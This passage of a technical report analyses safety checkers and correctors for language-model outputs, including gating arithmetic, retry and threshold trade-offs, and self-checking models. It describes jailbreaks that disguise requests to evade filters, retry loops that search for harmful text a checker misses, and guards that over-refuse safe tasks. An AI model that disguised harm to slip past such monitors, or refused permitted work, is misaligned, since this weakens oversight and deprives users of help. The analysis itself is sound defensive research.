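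Cutting the replies was not necessarily harmful, since Llama2-70B-Chat was known for long, cautious replies and some may have improved when shortened. The evidence on helpfulness is mixed. The seven-billion-parameter Aligner barely changed it, while the smallest improved it by about 20% and the largest by about 8%. Ji and colleagues report small improvements for every base model on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, so Aligner does not seem to have damaged ordinary correct answers.

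Much of the length Aligner added to GPT-4's responses probably came from expanding refusals. When asked for brothels in Tokyo that accept foreigners, GPT-4 declined in a single sentence. Aligner expanded this into a paragraph that also declined, but it brought up sex with minors, which the user had not mentioned, and suggested joining a community group. A one-line refusal contains nothing harmful to remove, so some of GPT-4's 27% harmlessness gain may reflect a preference for refusals with explanations.

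The corrector can also change answers without changing their average length. Alpaca-7B's answers stayed almost exactly as long as before, yet they had the largest gain in harmlessness. The relevant figure for an operator would be the share of safe answers that the corrector returned word for word, which the paper does not report.

### One corrector for each criterion

Ngweta and colleagues gave each of their three correctors its own small checker, and they call the pair an inspector and an aligner.

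All the training data is synthetic. The researchers wrote 20 sample questions and had Falcon-40B, an open model without chat training, generate new topics and questions from them. For each criterion, another prompt stated the principles and gave worked examples, each with a response, a critique and a correction. For ethics, the principles were care, politeness and fairness. Falcon-40B then followed the pattern to write a flawed response and its correction for each new question. This produced a little over 100,000 triples for each criterion. Adding a criterion only requires a new prompt.

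The correctors are small language models, from GPT-2 Large to Phi-2, trained with the same loss as Aligner. The inspectors are classifiers built on BERT, an early language model that needs little compute to run. They learn to score original answers as 0 and corrected ones as 1. An original answer counts as 0 even if nothing was wrong with it, so this is not quite the same as learning to recognise harm.

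All three inspectors score each response, and any score below 0.5 calls for the matching corrector. Suppose a group of responses scores lowest on helpfulness, then ethics, then accuracy. The helpfulness corrector runs first, on the responses with a helpfulness score below 0.5, and the inspectors score the results again. The ethics corrector then runs only on responses whose ethics score is still below 0.5, and the accuracy corrector follows in the same way.

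Re-scoring saves work when one correction also fixes another problem. In tests on Llama-2-70B, most of the improvement in all three scores came from the first corrector applied. The criteria can also conflict. In the simulation, two conflicting correctors kept undoing each other's changes and never produced a response that passed both inspectors within five steps. One of the worked examples for helpfulness shows how this could happen. The user asks whether all Christians are hypocrites, and the original response declines to answer. The model "correction" says that some are because they rarely practise what they preach, and the ethics corrector might reverse that change.

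On BeaverTails, Ngweta and colleagues tested mainly the four harm categories closest to their criteria, including hate speech and discrimination. The table shows how often a judge preferred answers corrected by the Phi-2 version. In each cell, the first figure is from GPT-4 and the bracketed figure is from PairRM, an open model that ranks answers.

| Base model | Preferred to the uncorrected answer (%) | Preferred to the chat-trained version's answer (%) | Preferred to Aligner's correction (%) |
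|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 79.9 (77.0) | 68.7 (67.0) | 38.5 (42.7) |
| Llama-2-13B | 81.1 (75.5) | 66.3 (66.0) | 35.4 (36.8) |
| Llama-2-70B | 79.7 (78.0) | 71.5 (50.5) | 39.1 (44.2) |

The correctors clearly improved on models without safety training. It is less certain that they beat safety training, because the two judges differ by 21 points for Llama-2-70B. Across all 14 BeaverTails categories, the corrected answers of Llama-2-13B beat the uncorrected ones, but they did less well against the chat version in categories that the three criteria do not cover.

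Both judges preferred Aligner's corrections, but Aligner had trained partly on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is closely related to BeaverTails. On Ngweta and colleagues' own synthetic questions, GPT-4 instead preferred the Phi-2 corrections 60% to 65% of the time. Each system did better on questions like those it had trained on. The section on benchmark results covers later independent tests of both systems.

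None of this isolates the effect of the gate. Ngweta and colleagues compared single correctors running on every response with all three correctors running behind inspectors, so the number of correctors changed along with the gating. The gated set and the helpfulness corrector alone, running on every response, were each preferred to uncorrected Llama-2-70B about 83% of the time.

### What a correction can keep, and how it can fail

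The landlord who wants to frighten his tenant probably has a legitimate aim too, such as getting the overdue rent or ending the tenancy. How much the corrected response still helps him with that aim depends on the form of the correction.

| Outcome | What the landlord might receive | What remains of his legitimate aim |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | The base model's message as written | Everything, with any harm |
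| Local edit | The message without "I know where you work" | Most of the wording |
| Full rewrite | A new message that states the rent owed and proposes a date to talk | The wish to settle the dispute, but little of the text |
| Added warning | The threat, after a note that removing a tenant's belongings may be illegal | Everything, with the harm |
| Refusal | A statement that the system cannot help | Nothing, unless it suggests an alternative |

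The corrector should leave the polite rent reminder unchanged. A local edit works when the harm is confined to a phrase that the rest of the response does not depend on. For example, when a user crudely demanded a social security number, Llama2-70B-Chat refused but ended with a scolding passage. Aligner kept the refusal word for word and replaced the scolding with advice on protecting personal information.

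Adding a warning works when the information is legitimate but risky to act on, because only the warning was missing. It doesn't fix a response that is harmful in itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* would count the landlord's warning followed by the threat as safety-washed compliance.

Local edits are the most likely to leave harm in the response. If the corrector deletes only "I know where you work" from the landlord's message, the message still contains the threat to put the tenant's things on the street by Sunday. Instructing the corrector to change as little as possible makes this failure more likely, particularly when the threat runs through the whole message.

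Full rewrites are more likely to lose content. When a user asked how to insult someone's intelligence without offensive language, GPT-4 offered one mild phrase and recommended being respectful. Aligner removed the phrase and kept the recommendation, so the user got no answer to a fairly innocent question. Some rewrites amount to refusals. Alpaca-7B had listed ways to hurt someone without being arrested, and Aligner replaced the list with advice to communicate openly. That was the right result, but nothing in the original answer was worth keeping, so a stock refusal would have been as safe and taken less compute.

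A corrector can also introduce errors. One user said they had built a shelf from odd parts, and Llama2-70B-Chat congratulated them and offered to help with concerns such as stability. The largest Aligner replaced this with an unfounded assurance that the shelf would be sturdy, followed by several rambling lines. The original response was safe, and the correction was arguably less safe. A corrector could also introduce errors into the landlord's message by making up a rent figure or a legal notice period.

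Training examples can teach these habits. In one of Ngweta and colleagues' factual examples, the correction replaces the response "Unknown" with a longer sentence, although the critique identifies nothing wrong with it. In one of their ethics examples, the response says people on death row should be executed at once, and the correction argues for delay to allow appeals. The correction is milder but still takes a side on a contested question where a neutral answer was possible.

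### Choosing between a warning, a question and a refusal

If each form suits different cases, a checker that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't give the system enough information to choose between them. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called JudiAct to pick one of four actions for requests with or without images. It can check the request before the base model answers, or check the finished answer.

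"Allow" means the system delivers the finished answer unchanged. "Warn" means the answer needs a safe revision that preserves its permissible purpose. "Review" means something important is unknown and the system should ask the user about it. "Refuse" means the system blocks the answer. In the paper's main example, someone asks where the lift is and attaches a picture that shows fire and smoke. Directions to the lift would be dangerous, but a refusal would leave the person without help, so the right action is "warn", with guidance on getting out safely. An answer that recommends a fire extinguisher with an illegible label would call for "review", because the type of extinguisher matters.

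JudiAct first writes three short statements saying what the input establishes, what condition the help depends on, and which safety rule applies. It then reads these alongside the original input and chooses the action. He and colleagues trained it from Qwen3-VL-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 labelled requests and answers. The labelling was difficult even for people, with two annotators choosing the same action 85.5% of the time. Over a third of their disagreements were between "allow" and "warn". For a finished answer, choosing between those two means deciding whether it needs correcting at all.

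On a test set built the same way as the training data, JudiAct's F1 for finished answers was 90 for "allow", 81 for "refuse", 68 for "warn" and 46 for "review". The "warn" and "review" scores, though its lowest, were far higher than the untrained base model's.

To test how these choices affected what users received, He and colleagues placed JudiAct either before or after generation, with Qwen3-VL-4B as the base model. Before generation, "warn" prompted the base model to answer with the necessary precautions. After generation, it prompted the model to revise its answer once, using a fixed instruction that did not include JudiAct's findings. "Review" and "refuse" returned fixed messages in both positions.

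| Measure (%, higher is better) | No guard | Before generation | After generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine benchmarks | 72.3 | 78.9 | 78.4 |
| Average of the five that focus on harmful requests | 76.5 | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 96.4 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 75.0 | 95.5 | 76.0 |
| MSSBench, safe physical tasks | 97.6 | 69.0 | 36.6 |
| MSSBench, unsafe physical tasks | 5.5 | 63.4 | 84.0 |

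The averages are almost identical, but the results behind them differ greatly. On XSTest, judging the answer preserved far more help with harmless prompts, as Hu and colleagues found for filtering. It added almost nothing on the unsafe prompts. The scoring may partly explain this, since XSTest measures refusals and gives no obvious credit for a safe answer that still helps.

MSSBench, which includes instructions for an assistant acting in a home or workshop, showed the opposite pattern. After generation, JudiAct stopped most of the unsafe tasks but also refused 55% of the safe ones, and it chose "warn" for only 4%. A "warn" verdict requests a revision, which might have rescued the safe tasks that were refused.

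The strongest guard with only two verdicts, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, averaged 77.4% after generation, one point below JudiAct. It did better than JudiAct on the five benchmarks of harmful requests (90.1%) but worse on the four that also reward useful help (61.5%, compared with 68.8% for JudiAct). JudiAct's extra actions therefore seem to have helped mainly because it withheld less. He and colleagues do not report a run in which "warn" led to a plain refusal, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from the revisions. They tested only one base model and one training run. JudiAct took a median of 4.5 seconds to reach a decision, before any rewriting began.

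## How the checker's errors limit the correction

If the checker in a gated pipeline misses the landlord's threat, the landlord receives it unchanged, however good the corrector is. An always-on corrector processes every response, so it could fix any harmful one but could also spoil any good one. A few rates determine which pipeline's risk is larger.

### The arithmetic of a gate

The model below is this report's own simplification, not a published result. It uses seven quantities.

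| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Share of responses that are harmful |
| r | Recall of the checker |
| f | False-positive rate of the checker |
| c | Chance that the corrector fixes a harmful response that the checker flagged |
| m | Chance that the corrector would fix a harmful response that the checker missed |
| g | Chance that the corrector makes a safe response harmful |
| d | Chance that the corrector spoils a safe response, leaving it safe but less useful |

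In a gated pipeline, harmful responses that the checker flags make up a share pr of the total, and the corrector fixes prc. The harm left over is p − prc, or p(1 − rc). The checker also flags a share (1 − p)f by mistake, and the corrector can damage those:

> harm remaining, gated = p(1 − rc) + (1 − p)fg
>
> spoiled answers, gated = (1 − p)fd

An always-on corrector also fixes some of the responses that a checker would have missed, but it handles every safe response too:

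> harm remaining, always-on = p(1 − rc − (1 − r)m) + (1 − p)g
>
> spoiled answers, always-on = (1 − p)d

Comparing the two harm formulas shows that a gate lowers harm only if

> p(1 − r)m < (1 − p)(1 − f)g

The left side is the harm that an always-on corrector would fix but the gate lets through. The right side is the harm that an always-on corrector would add to safe responses that the gate leaves alone. If the corrector never makes a safe response harmful, g is zero and adding a gate cannot reduce harm, though it can still keep the corrector from spoiling some answers and reduce computing.

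### A worked example

Suppose the base model writes 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. The checker has a recall of 0.67 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The corrector fixes 95% of harmful responses, whether or not the checker would have flagged them. It spoils 10% of safe responses and makes none harmful.

The checker flags 134 of the harmful responses, and the corrector fixes about 127 of them and fails on about 7. The checker misses the other 66 harmful responses, so they never reach the corrector. The checker also flags 40 safe responses, and the corrector spoils 4 of them. The table compares these results with those for a more sensitive checker and for no gate.

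| Design | Harmful responses left | Safe answers spoiled | Corrector calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with r = 0.67, f = 0.05 | 73 | 4 | 174 |
| Gate with r = 0.90, f = 0.20 | 29 | 16 | 340 |
| Always-on | 10 | 80 | 1,000 |

The corrector's rates in this example are assumptions, but the checker's error rates are similar to those of real checkers. Azmat and colleagues measured the recall of 0.67 for granite-aligner on BeaverTails. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and flagged 4.8% of safe ones, which in this example would leave 76 harmful responses and spoil 4 answers. WildGuard missed 10.9% and flagged 13.1%, which would leave 31 and spoil 10. ShieldGemma 9B missed the most, half the harmful items, which would leave 105.

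With the first checker, a perfect corrector would still leave 66 harmful responses, while a perfect checker with the original corrector would leave only 10. The checker is therefore the main limit here, but this isn't true of every kind of correction. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) had LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small, old model, answer school maths problems and then retry the answers that a detector flagged. If a retry repairs wrong answers at a rate R and damages right ones at a rate D, retrying helps only when the detector's precision is above D/(R + D). Retries repaired 12.3% of the flagged wrong answers and damaged 74.6% of the flagged right ones, so the precision had to be above about 86%, and it was just under 88%. Of 540 retries, 58 fixed a wrong answer and 50 broke a right one. Even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have led to only about 66 more correct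 answers across the 1,319 questions.

The same formula with the worked example's rates gives a break-even precision below 10%. Harmful responses are easier to repair than wrong answers in one respect, because the corrector can always refuse, which is unhelpful but safe, whereas a model that cannot solve a maths problem has no equivalent option.

Whether to remove the gate also depends heavily on the share of responses that are harmful. At 20%, removing it prevents about 63 harmful responses and spoils 76 more answers, which is worthwhile if a harmful response is even slightly worse than a spoiled one. In everyday use, the share may be closer to 1%, or 100 harmful responses in 10,000. The gated design would leave 36 of these harmful and spoil about 50 answers, while the always-on design would leave 5 and spoil 990. Removing the gate would then be worthwhile only if a harmful response were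 at least 30 times as bad as a spoiled answer.

A low share of harmful responses also makes g more important. If 20% of responses are harmful, an always-on corrector would have to make over 8% of safe responses harmful before a gate reduced harm, but if only 1% are harmful, one in 300 would be enough. Aligner's unfounded claim that a homemade shelf would be sturdy suggests that the true rate is not zero, but a rate of one in 300 would be hard to detect without a large test.

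The model probably underestimates how many safe responses the gated design would spoil. It assumes that the corrector is no more likely to spoil a wrongly flagged response than any other safe one, but whatever leads the checker to flag a safe response may also lead the corrector to spoil it. If the corrector spoiled half of the 40 safe responses that the first checker flagged, the gated design would spoil 20 responses instead of 4.

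### When the checker and corrector share blind spots

The example also assumes that the corrector is as good on responses the checker missed as on those it flagged. In practice, m is likely to be lower than c, because harm that gets past a checker tends to be subtle and a corrector trained on similar data may miss it too. With m at 0.5, the always-on design would leave about 40 harmful responses instead of 10. With m at zero, it would leave 73, as many as the gate, while still spoiling 80 answers and making 1,000 corrector calls. The case for always-on correction is therefore weaker when the corrector and the checker miss the same kinds of harm.

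Some designs make shared blind spots more likely. Campbell and colleagues build their correctors, and the router that chooses between them, on the same base model. One guard model, Granite Guardian, also labelled the harms in the training data for all of them. If Granite Guardian tends to mislabel a certain kind of harm, the router and the correctors may handle it badly too.

Using unrelated models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more similar between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between models that are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared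 language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that both kinds tended to err on the same cases, and that running one after the other gained little.

These studies compare models that judge or answer questions, so they don't measure m. A corrector can remove harm without recognising it, for instance by softening every response it receives. Results from Azmat and colleagues give some reason to think m is above zero. On BeaverTails, an always-on corrector called w2s-aligner substantially changed at least 79% of the harmful responses, while granite-aligner flagged 67%. Even if w2s-aligner changed every response that granite-aligner flagged, it must also have changed over a third of those that granite-aligner missed. Some of those changes may not have removed the harm, so to measure m, an operator would have to run the corrector on harmful responses that the checker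 missed and have people judge the results.

Adding a second checker and correcting a response if either one flags it would also reduce misses, whereas ETA requires both to flag it. Two checkers with a recall of 0.67 would together reach 0.89 if their misses were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. If the two checkers' misses had that correlation, their combined recall would be about 0.84. This is still a large improvement, but the pair would also flag more safe responses than either checker alone.

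### Checking the correction

A pipeline can also run the checker again on the corrected text and retry until a version passes. Suppose the corrector now fixes only 80% of the responses it receives, and the checker has the same error rates as before (r = 0.67, f = 0.05). Without a second check, 20% of the corrections are still harmful. With one, a given attempt has two ways to pass:

> safe and accepted = c(1 − f) = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76
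>
> harmful and accepted = (1 − c)(1 − r) = 0.20 × 0.33 = 0.066

The second check accepts 82.6% of attempts. Harmful attempts that pass make up 6.6% of all attempts, so about 8% of accepted attempts are harmful (0.066/0.826). If each retry is independent, this share stays the same however many attempts it takes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the general rule that more attempts raise the chance of ending with a good answer, but only up to the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are good.

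In the example with 200 harmful responses, the second check would reduce the failed corrections from about 27 to 11. It would not change the 66 responses that the first check missed, so the total number still harmful would fall only from 93 to 77. A single check with the more sensitive checker would reduce that total to 56, although it would also flag more safe responses.

Real retries are unlikely to be independent, so the 8% figure is probably too low. Retrying until a version passes is effectively a search for text that the checker accepts, which includes both safe text and the kinds of harmful text it misses. The checker would probably reject a rewrite that told the tenant to leave by Sunday "or else", but it might accept a veiled threat such as "I'd hate for your colleagues to hear about this". If the checker's recall on failed rewrites were 0.3 instead of 0.67, about 16% of the accepted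 corrections would be harmful, not much better than with no second check.

Retries also concentrate on the hardest cases. Suppose the corrector always succeeds on three-quarters of the flagged responses, the easy cases, but only 20% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is still 80%, and 8% of the rewrites that pass at the first attempt are harmful, as before. Nearly all the easy cases pass at that attempt, so most of the retries are on hard ones. The harmful share rises to 37% of the rewrites that pass at the second attempt and 55% of those that pass at the third. A pipeline that kept retrying until everything passed would deliver harmful text in about 15% of cases.

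Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They had models write up to 200 solutions to each programming task, accepted the first that passed the standard tests, and then checked it with a larger set of hidden tests. The more attempts a model needed, the more likely the accepted solution was to be faulty. When they set the harm of a faulty solution at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computing. The result supports allowing only a few retries before refusing, although code tests are not safety checkers.

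A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that corrections are safe. In PolicyMem, the checker accepted 99.1% of the flagged responses after one rewrite, but Bei and colleagues had used the same checker to select the rewriter's training examples. The rewriter may have learned to write safe text, or only text that this checker accepts, and we cannot tell which from the acceptance rate. Bei and colleagues also collected scores from other models, which are better evidence.

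An operator could instead check one rewrite several times and take a majority vote. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that repeated checks of the same text can average out the checker's random errors, unlike producing new text until something passes. If three checks erred independently, a majority vote would raise recall from 0.67 to about 0.75 and cut the false-positive rate from 5% to under 1%. Both rates would stay the same if the checks always made the same errors.

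Iyengar found that voting helps in some settings and not in others. He compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with the majority vote of nine calls, using a pool of eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, nine calls accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for one call. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges share, and a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

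### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad a harmful response is compared with a spoiled one. Let H be the cost of a harmful response reaching the user and S the cost of a spoiled answer. If q is the probability that a particular response is harmful, running the corrector prevents an expected cost of qcH and adds one of (1 − q)(dS + gH). The corrector should therefore run when

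> q > (dS + gH) / (cH + dS + gH)

With equal costs and g at zero, the right side becomes d/(c + d), which is Hegde's break-even precision in different letters.

Suppose a harmful response is ten times as bad as a spoiled one. With the worked example's corrector, which fixes 95% and spoils 10%, the threshold is about 1%. If the pipeline blocked flagged responses instead, the user would lose a whole answer with every false alarm, so c and d would both be 1 and the threshold would be about 9%. A good corrector makes false alarms less damaging, so the operator can use a more sensitive checker.

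A 1% threshold on the probability of harm can be equivalent to the usual default score threshold of 0.5. If a guard's scores are calibrated on data that is half harmful, a score of 0.5 means the text fits the harmful and safe examples equally well. In traffic where only 1% of responses are harmful, a response with that score has about a 1% chance of being harmful. The default would then be roughly right for this corrector and these costs, but only by coincidence.

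Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 doesn't solve the problem, because F1 doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that either act on a decision automatically or send it to a person for review. When a wrong action was counted as ten times as bad as a review, the right rule was to act automatically only with at least 90% confidence. For one well-calibrated model, a threshold calculated from this ratio gave an average loss equivalent to 0.248 reviews per item, compared with 0.234 for a threshold fitted to labelled data. When a wrong action was counted as a hundred times as bad as a review, fitting could be worse. For another model, the fitted threshold depended on a handful of errors and gave an average loss of 0.90 on new data, compared with 0.59 for the calculated one.

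Correcting every output is the same as using a gate with a threshold of zero. If the checker's scores were accurate probabilities and the corrector's rates were known, a gate with the right threshold would therefore never have a higher expected loss than always correcting, and it would usually need fewer corrector calls. In practice, the scores may be too coarse to set the threshold precisely. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before its verdict were at zero or one. When false positives were limited to 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard trained to output only a label had smoother scores, with an average calibration error of 4.3%, which a simple rescaling reduced to 1.5%.

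Developers can build guards that let the operator adjust the threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents one, and argues that Qwen3Guard does not allow this because it writes its verdict as text. However, Lek and colleagues did obtain scores from Qwen3Guard.

Operators who cannot quantify the costs can set a limit on false positives instead. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for keeping the false-positive rate under a chosen limit and tests it on phishing emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the method reduced the false-positive rate from 4% to 0.8%, but recall fell from 0.938 to 0.875.

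Whether that exchange would be worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged responses. Suppose a safety checker had the same rates on 10,000 responses, 100 of them harmful. If the pipeline blocked flagged responses, the stricter setting would save about 317 good answers and let through 6 more harmful ones, which would be worthwhile unless a harmful response was more than 50 times as bad as a lost answer. If the pipeline instead sent flagged responses to the worked example's corrector, the stricter setting would save only about 32 good answers and let through the same 6 harmful ones. That would be worthwhile only if a harmful response was no more than about five times as bad as a spoiled answer.

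## Using one model for both jobs

Several designs avoid some of the overhead of separate models by sharing parts between the checker and the corrector. Granite-aligner shares the most, because one set of weights produces the verdict and the correction in a single output. A model that reviews its own answer also uses one set of weights, but checks and corrects in separate steps. With adapters, the two jobs share only the base model, and each has its own added weights.

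### A verdict and a correction in one output

Azmat and colleagues built granite-aligner by fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 3.2. The model's verdict is the first word of its output, so the verdict cannot depend on the correction. If the model writes "No" after reading the landlord's threat, it then copies the threat, even if it could have written a good correction.

If the model gives its verdict first, software can stop it after "No" and deliver the original response, which avoids the time and risk of copying. The operator can also raise recall by lowering the probability of "Yes" at which a response is corrected. The software would then have to insert "Yes" where the model would have written "No", and the correction that followed might be weak because the same model had classified the text as harmless.

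Two other correctors in the same tests, w2s-aligner and ethical-aligner, do not state a verdict. W2s-aligner is prompted only to edit a question and answer to make them more helpful and harmless. Azmat and colleagues inferred the verdict from the similarity between input and output, counting an input as harmful if the similarity fell below a threshold such as 0.5.

This substitute can easily mislead. One of the similarity measures, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. If a corrector deleted only "I know where you work" from the landlord's message, 11 of the 16 words would remain and the score would be about 0.81. The response would count as safe, although the corrector had removed a threat. If the corrector thoroughly reworded the polite rent reminder, the reminder would count as harmful.

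Results also depend on the measure used. On BeaverTails, w2s-aligner had a recall of 0.85 with one measure and 0.79 with another. Ethical-aligner changed almost every response, so its recall was about 0.98 or higher, but its accuracy was only about 57%, roughly what it would get by flagging every response.

Granite-aligner took about 11 to 14 seconds to process a batch of 16 prompts with answers from Llama 3 or Mistral, compared with 20 to 22 seconds for w2s-aligner. However, w2s-aligner has seven billion parameters, so these times don't show how much time the combined design alone saves.

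### A model that reviews its own answer

A general-purpose model can also write an answer, criticise it and revise it in separate steps. In an early test of whether the criticism helps, *Constitutional AI* compared revisions written after a critique with revisions written without one. It scored both with a preference model, a type of reward model.

Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. In samples from a 52-billion-parameter model, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. A large model could apparently improve an answer without correctly describing what was wrong with it. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, though inaccurate critiques do little to help with that. The models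 date from 2022, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Finding a fault and fixing it may therefore depend on different abilities. Two results from earlier sections support this. Ding and colleagues kept ECSO's self-assessment but replaced its correction step with ETA's, which prevented most unsafe responses to one attack. Hegde found that most retries failed to repair wrong maths answers that a detector had flagged. Fixing was the weaker step in both studies, though both used small models from 2023.

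Later results suggest that finding the harm is also difficult when an attacker has disguised the request. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2026), Cao, Xu and colleagues tested two reasoning models from 2025, which can reflect on safety before they reply. Across two jailbreak methods, DeepSeek-R1 gave safe responses 76% of the time and OpenAI's o4-mini 80%. A much smaller model that Cao and colleagues had trained to check its own draft gave safe responses 93% of the time.

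### Training a model to check its own draft

Cao and colleagues call their method ReSA. Like any check on the response, it relies on the harm being clear in the answer even when a jailbreak disguises the request. In one request from their data, the user says that understanding how counterfeit IDs are made helps law enforcement. The request sounds reasonable, but an outline of the answer would be a list of steps for making a counterfeit ID.

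The trained model first writes a hidden section. In it, the model summarises the answer it would naturally give, usually in one to five sentences, and then analyses whether that summary breaks a safety policy. If the summary is safe, the model writes the full answer; otherwise it gives a fixed refusal. The user sees only the answer or the refusal.

For the landlord's request, the summary might describe a message that tells the tenant to leave by Sunday and hints that the landlord knows where the tenant works. The model would then identify the threat in its analysis and refuse the request. ReSA is therefore closer to check and block than to correction. The exception is self-harm, for which 524 training examples teach the model to reply supportively. ReSA also changes the base model's weights, so it is an alternative to a post-hoc pipeline.

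The training set has 80,426 examples. Over half are harmless requests, many written like jailbreaks to discourage over-refusal. Most chat models refuse to draft harmful answers, so Cao and colleagues used Dolphin, a model without safety training. Other models wrote the summaries and safety analyses. Llama Guard 3 then filtered the data, keeping only harmful requests with unsafe drafts and harmless requests with safe ones.

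A second version uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to imitate. The model gets a reward when Llama Guard rates the summary and the final answer safe, and when it answers a harmless request without refusing.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The StrongREJECT figures are averages over plain requests and seven sets of jailbreaks. The filter is Llama Guard, which blocks responses it flags.

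| Measure (%, higher is better) | Base model | With filter | ReSA, examples only | ReSA, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, judged safe by Llama Guard | 50.1 | 78.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| StrongREJECT, judged safe by HarmBench classifier | 65.3 | 87.1 | 95.8 | 99.6 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 93.6 | 93.6 | 97.2 | 99.2 |
| Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 96.0 |
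| Average on maths, coding and general knowledge | 61.9 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 57.6 |

Llama Guard filtered the training data, supplied part of the reward and judged the results, so the first row is likely to favour ReSA. The HarmBench classifier was not used in training and ranked the systems in the same order, although the version trained on examples beat the filter by 9 points, compared with 12 under Llama Guard.

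Training Llama to check itself also lowered its general ability by 2 to 4 points, while the filter left it almost unchanged. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the reinforcement-learning version refused about 11% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with under 1% before training.

The draft seems to account for only part of the improvement. Cao and colleagues also built their own version of OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, in which a model reasons about safety policies before it answers but does not draft an answer first. On the two jailbreak methods used to test the reasoning models, this version gave safe responses 90% of the time, compared with 93% for ReSA trained on examples.

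A little training produced most of the benefit. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on 100 examples raised the average safety score on four tests from 0.49 to 0.88, and training on all 80,426 raised it to 0.94. The small set also reduced the share of harmless prompts answered from 93% to 87%. Cao and colleagues argue that untrained models don't know safety policies well enough to check themselves. But a hundred examples can teach only a limited amount about policy, so the model may already have been able to recognise most of the harm and mainly needed to learn the procedure.

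Rewarding safe summaries may also make the check less important. The summary was useful because it exposed hidden harm. If training teaches the model to write only safe summaries, the check has less to detect, and safety depends more on how the model drafts. Cao and colleagues present safe summaries as an advantage because a provider could then show the hidden section to users.

### The case against external filters

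Cao and colleagues argue that external filters are still vulnerable to jailbreaks, require a second model, work only on complete answers, and can respond only by refusing.

Their evidence for the first point is weaker than it looks. Llama Guard served as both the filter and the judge. As the judge, it classified about 22% of the responses that passed the filter as unsafe on average, but none when the requests were undisguised. If both roles used the same version, the filter and the judge must have received different text. The filter probably received each response with the disguised request, while the judge received it with the original harmful one. If so, an operator might fix much of the problem by changing the filter's input. ETA does something similar by replacing the user's question with a fixed request.

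The point about refusals applies to check and block but not to gated correction. On 153 self-harm requests, judge models preferred ReSA's replies to the filtered base model's, with scores of 0.82 and 0.83 for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen, where 0.5 is a tie. But the filtered model had no corrector, so the test doesn't show whether a supportive rewrite would have done as well.

Cao and colleagues' timings only partly support their point about computational overhead. They compare how many seconds ReSA and the base model alone take on a whole test set, and leave out the filter.

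| Base model and version | Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Maths problems (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 190 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ReSA | 27 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ReSA adaptive | 29 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 177 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ReSA | 46 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ReSA adaptive | 27 | 62 |

ReSA is faster on harmful requests because a jailbroken base model often keeps writing until it reaches its length limit, while ReSA stops at a short refusal. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so the maths column is a better guide to ordinary running time. On maths, drafting and checking added 14% to Llama's time and 33% to Qwen's.

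The adaptive version removes most of this delay. Cao and colleagues added 1,000 ordinary examples without the hidden section, so the model learned to answer normal questions directly. In effect, the model decides from the request alone whether to use that section. Jailbreaks disguise requests, so an attacker could try to make a harmful one look ordinary enough that the model skips the check, although the adaptive version was about as safe overall as the original in Cao and colleagues' tests.

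### Adapters that reuse the base model's work

Developers can also keep the base model's weights fixed and add a small adapter for each job. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA adds a matrix, Δ, to a weight matrix W in the base model. Δ has a simple structure, so it can be stored using far fewer numbers than W. One copy of the base model can then write, check and correct, using one Δ for checking and another for correcting.

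Ordinary LoRA is slow when a system switches between jobs. A language model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, and stores them so that it doesn't have to recompute them when processing later tokens. LoRA's added weights change these vectors, so a LoRA checker cannot reuse the ones the base model stored and has to process the whole conversation again. A LoRA corrector then has to do the same.

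Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by applying the added weights only after a trigger, a short sequence of tokens that usually follows the text to be checked. If X represents the tokens inside the model, the keys are:

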